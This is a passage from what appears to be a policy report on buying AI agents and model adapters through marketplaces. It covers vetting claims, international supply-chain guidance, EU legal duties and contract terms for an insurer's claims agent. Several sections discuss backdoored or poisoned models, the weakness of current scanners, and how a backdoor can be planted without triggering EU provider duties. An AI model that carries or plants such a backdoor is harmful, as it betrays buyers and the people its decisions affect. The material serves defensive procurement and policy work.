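| Microsoft Marketplace | Partly, through functional and responsible-AI tests for some agents | Microsoft: a "trusted source" for AI apps and agents | Microsoft's *Marketplace Terms* (2026): the "entire risk" of using the marketplace |
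| AgentExchange | Partly, when reviewers run the product | Salesforce: its launch components had passed "rigorous security and customer reviews" | Salesforce's *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions* (2023): evaluating quality, security and functionality |
| AWS Marketplace, models | No test listed | AWS: a secure environment and a static scan of every product | Judging quality from descriptions, reviews and sample notebooks |

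None of these operators describes searching weights for backdoors or testing an agent on the kind of cases the buyer handles. This is understandable because backdoor scanners are still unreliable, but a buyer could easily take "trusted" or "rigorous" to mean that the review covers more than it does.

The contracts promise less than the advertising. Under Microsoft's terms, the buyer's contract of sale is with the publisher, and Microsoft gives no warranty. A buyer claiming against Microsoft over the marketplace can recover at most $5,000 in direct damages, unless local law or its main customer agreement provides otherwise. That cap is 0.5% of the $1 million that the insurer's faulty agent could pay out before anyone stopped it.

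When a seller restricts a machine-learning product on AWS, new customers can't subscribe, but AWS lets existing users on the product's list continue.

### The eight-country guidance and the Gradient Institute framework

Security agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States have issued joint guidance on AI supply chains. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published it in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The guidance creates no legal duties.

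The agencies give buyers a question to ask about each risk, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" They recommend that buyers require a bill of materials, quarantine and test outside data, keep a register of approved model versions, and plan for incidents at their suppliers. Suppliers should report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. Contracts could limit how suppliers use buyers' data for training, grant audit rights, require continuity of service, and divide responsibilities.

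Most of this advice agrees with the evidence on individual checks, but the advice to fine-tune, prune or compress a model before use calls for more caution. The agencies write that these techniques can reduce "some" poisoning attacks, but retraining on clean data does not remove backdoors reliably enough for a buyer to count it as a completed security check. The agencies also acknowledge that it can be hard to verify how well security tools work.

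The guidance addresses organisations that deploy or develop AI, so it assigns few duties to marketplace operators. A small firm that accepts standard terms online usually can't demand audit rights the way a large insurer can.

Reid and colleagues, at the Gradient Institute in Australia, are more explicit about who can act. Their August 2026 framework sorts systems of agents by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

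| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation, which governs every agent | Provenance | That organisation |
| Federated | Several organisations under a shared agreement, or a party between them | Mediation | Each organisation and the shared framework |
| Open | Nobody centrally, though participants may adopt common standards | Verification, or none | Each organisation and collective action |

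The framework concerns agents that interact, so applying it to purchased files takes some adaptation. A closed enterprise marketplace is closest to the federated tier, because sellers accept the operator's rules and the operator can suspend them. This gives the buyer some reason to trust a seller it has never met. An open hub such as Hugging Face is closest to the open tier. Hugging Face scans files and removes malicious ones, but it doesn't vouch for how a publisher trained a model, so the buyer has to verify what it can and contain the risk from what it can't.

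If the insurer runs the claims agent and it interacts only with the insurer's other agents, the system is under singular governance, even though its parts came from outside suppliers. Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and the vendor that runs its model as jointly deploying one agent. They also warn that a system can leave the singular-governance tier without anyone deciding that it should. If a claimant uses their own agent to submit documents, the insurer's agent is dealing with one that the insurer doesn't govern, and the insurer's internal rules can't control both.

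### Which duties are binding in the European Union

Amendments to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The new deadline for the uses listed in the act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

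The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and they can extend to a company that modifies somebody else's model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold: a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, for example documenting the new training data.

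The insurer is nowhere near this threshold. A common estimate of the computation used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Suppose the insurer's base model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. If the insurer retrains the agent on 210,000 claims of 2,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, it uses about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 4,000 times less than the threshold. The vendor's own training was probably on a similar scale to the insurer's. Because the test measures the computation used in training rather than the change in behaviour, a company can plant a backdoor in a model without becoming its provider.

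The claims agent is probably not a high-risk system either. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not motor claims handling. If the insurer repurposed the agent to price health policies, it would take on a provider's duties under Article 25. The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt.

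The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software. Its adopted text sets 11 September 2026 as the start of reporting duties and 11 December 2027 as the start of most others. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
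- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available

The same first two deadlines apply to reports of severe security incidents, and a final report is due a month after the notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties also cover products sold before the act applies in full.

The act's duties would help the insurer if criminals were exploiting a flaw in a packaged agent. They help less with the adapter, because the act defines software as computer code, and it is unclear whether a file of weights sold separately qualifies. The act generally doesn't cover agents that the seller only hosts, or free components that a hobbyist publishes non-commercially. The vendor wouldn't have to report a wrong fraud rate, because it isn't a vulnerability that an attacker exploits.

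### Whether marketplace vetting should be mandatory

One argument for legally requiring marketplaces to vet listings is that they have weak incentives to do it voluntarily. Buyers can't reward safety properties they can't see, and a marketplace that pays for strict reviews may lose sellers to one that doesn't. A minimum standard for all marketplaces would remove that disadvantage. It would help small buyers most, since they have no security staff and no power to negotiate. Marketplaces can already do several useful checks at low cost. Cases such as the fake Privacy Filter repository show how quickly a bad listing can spread.

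The main objection to compulsory testing is that nobody yet has a reliable test for the most worrying faults. A compulsory backdoor scan would raise the same false alarms and miss the same backdoors as a voluntary one, and buyers might test agents less themselves because a listing was officially approved.

Mandatory vetting could also concentrate power. Operators such as Microsoft and Salesforce sell their own agents alongside other companies' and would decide which competitors could list theirs. Volunteers who couldn't afford a review might move to sites with no checks at all. One hour of human review for each of Hugging Face's 3 million public models would keep about 1,700 people busy full-time for a year. By contrast, Tenable's registry had just over 100 listings when the company announced its deeper review.

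These arguments apply to different checks. Marketplaces could be required to verify commercial sellers' identities, scan for known malware, keep permanent version records and notify buyers of withdrawals. They could largely automate this work, and the burden would be small relative to the harm it could prevent. Current tests can't support certification of learned behaviour, so for now a better rule would require marketplaces to state what they tested, on which version, and what they didn't test.

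### What to put in the contract

The insurer can obtain some of the missing protection by contract, and in the EU it may already be required to. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires certain terms in contracts with suppliers of ongoing technology services. For critical or important functions, these include rights of access, inspection and audit, and an exit plan. The terms below add provisions specific to agents.

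| Subject | What the vendor agrees to | Why the insurer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Name the base model, teacher models, datasets and earlier adapters, with versions and hashes; state the fraud rate in the training data | Tests of ancestry can't reveal the seller's own data |
| Behavioural settings | List the system prompt, skills, thresholds and escalation rules, with the date of each change | The G7's minimum bill of materials leaves these out |
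| Changes | Give 30 days' notice of any new model, adapter or prompt, and keep the old version available during that time | A changed agent needs new acceptance tests |
| Incidents | Report a suspected backdoor, poisoned dataset or stolen signing key within 24 hours, including one at the vendor's own suppliers | The legal reporting duty may not cover weights or hosted agents |
| Testing | Allow the insurer to probe the agent, analyse its weights and share security findings with other buyers | Software licences often forbid reverse engineering |
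| Withdrawal | Help to identify affected versions and review past decisions | The insurer can't trace merged or retrained copies alone |

If the vendor has to run some of the tests itself, because it hosts the agent or the marketplace keeps the files closed, it can prepare for any cases the insurer gives it. The contract should therefore let an independent tester run these tests with cases the vendor hasn't seen.

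The insurer shouldn't rely on a promise that the agent contains no backdoor, because the vendor can't verify it either. The vendor can more usefully guarantee facts it knows: who could edit the training data, which models wrote any of it, which scans it ran and what they found. If one of these statements is false, the insurer can prove a breach without proving how the backdoor got in.

A cap on liability affects how carefully the vendor works. Suppose ten insurers use its adapter and pay $60,000 a year each. Better screening would cost the vendor $20,000 and reduce the chance of a serious fault from 3% to 1%. Such a fault would cost each insurer $1 million. The expected saving for the ten insurers is

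0.02 × 10 × $1,000,000 = $200,000

so the screening is well worth its cost. But if the contract limits liability to a year's fees, the vendor's own expected saving is only

0.02 × 10 × $60,000 = $12,000

and it would be cheaper for the vendor to skip the screening. With these figures, any cap above $100,000 per insurer makes screening pay. At the $5,000 in Microsoft's terms, a marketplace would save only $1,000 by doing the same work.

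A high cap helps only if the vendor can pay, and a small vendor can't pay ten insurers $1 million each. The insurer should therefore ask for proof of liability cover or lower the agent's payment limit to match what it could recover from the vendor. The vendor can fairly refuse to pay for losses that the insurer caused by changing the threshold or ignoring a recall. The logs described in the previous section would help to settle such disputes.

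The insurer couldn't use the EU's new product liability directive to recover fraudulent payments. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, but it compensates only natural persons, for harm such as injury or damage to private property. If the adapter came from an anonymous account on an open hub, the insurer would normally have only a licence that disclaims all warranties, and should assume that it will bear the whole loss.
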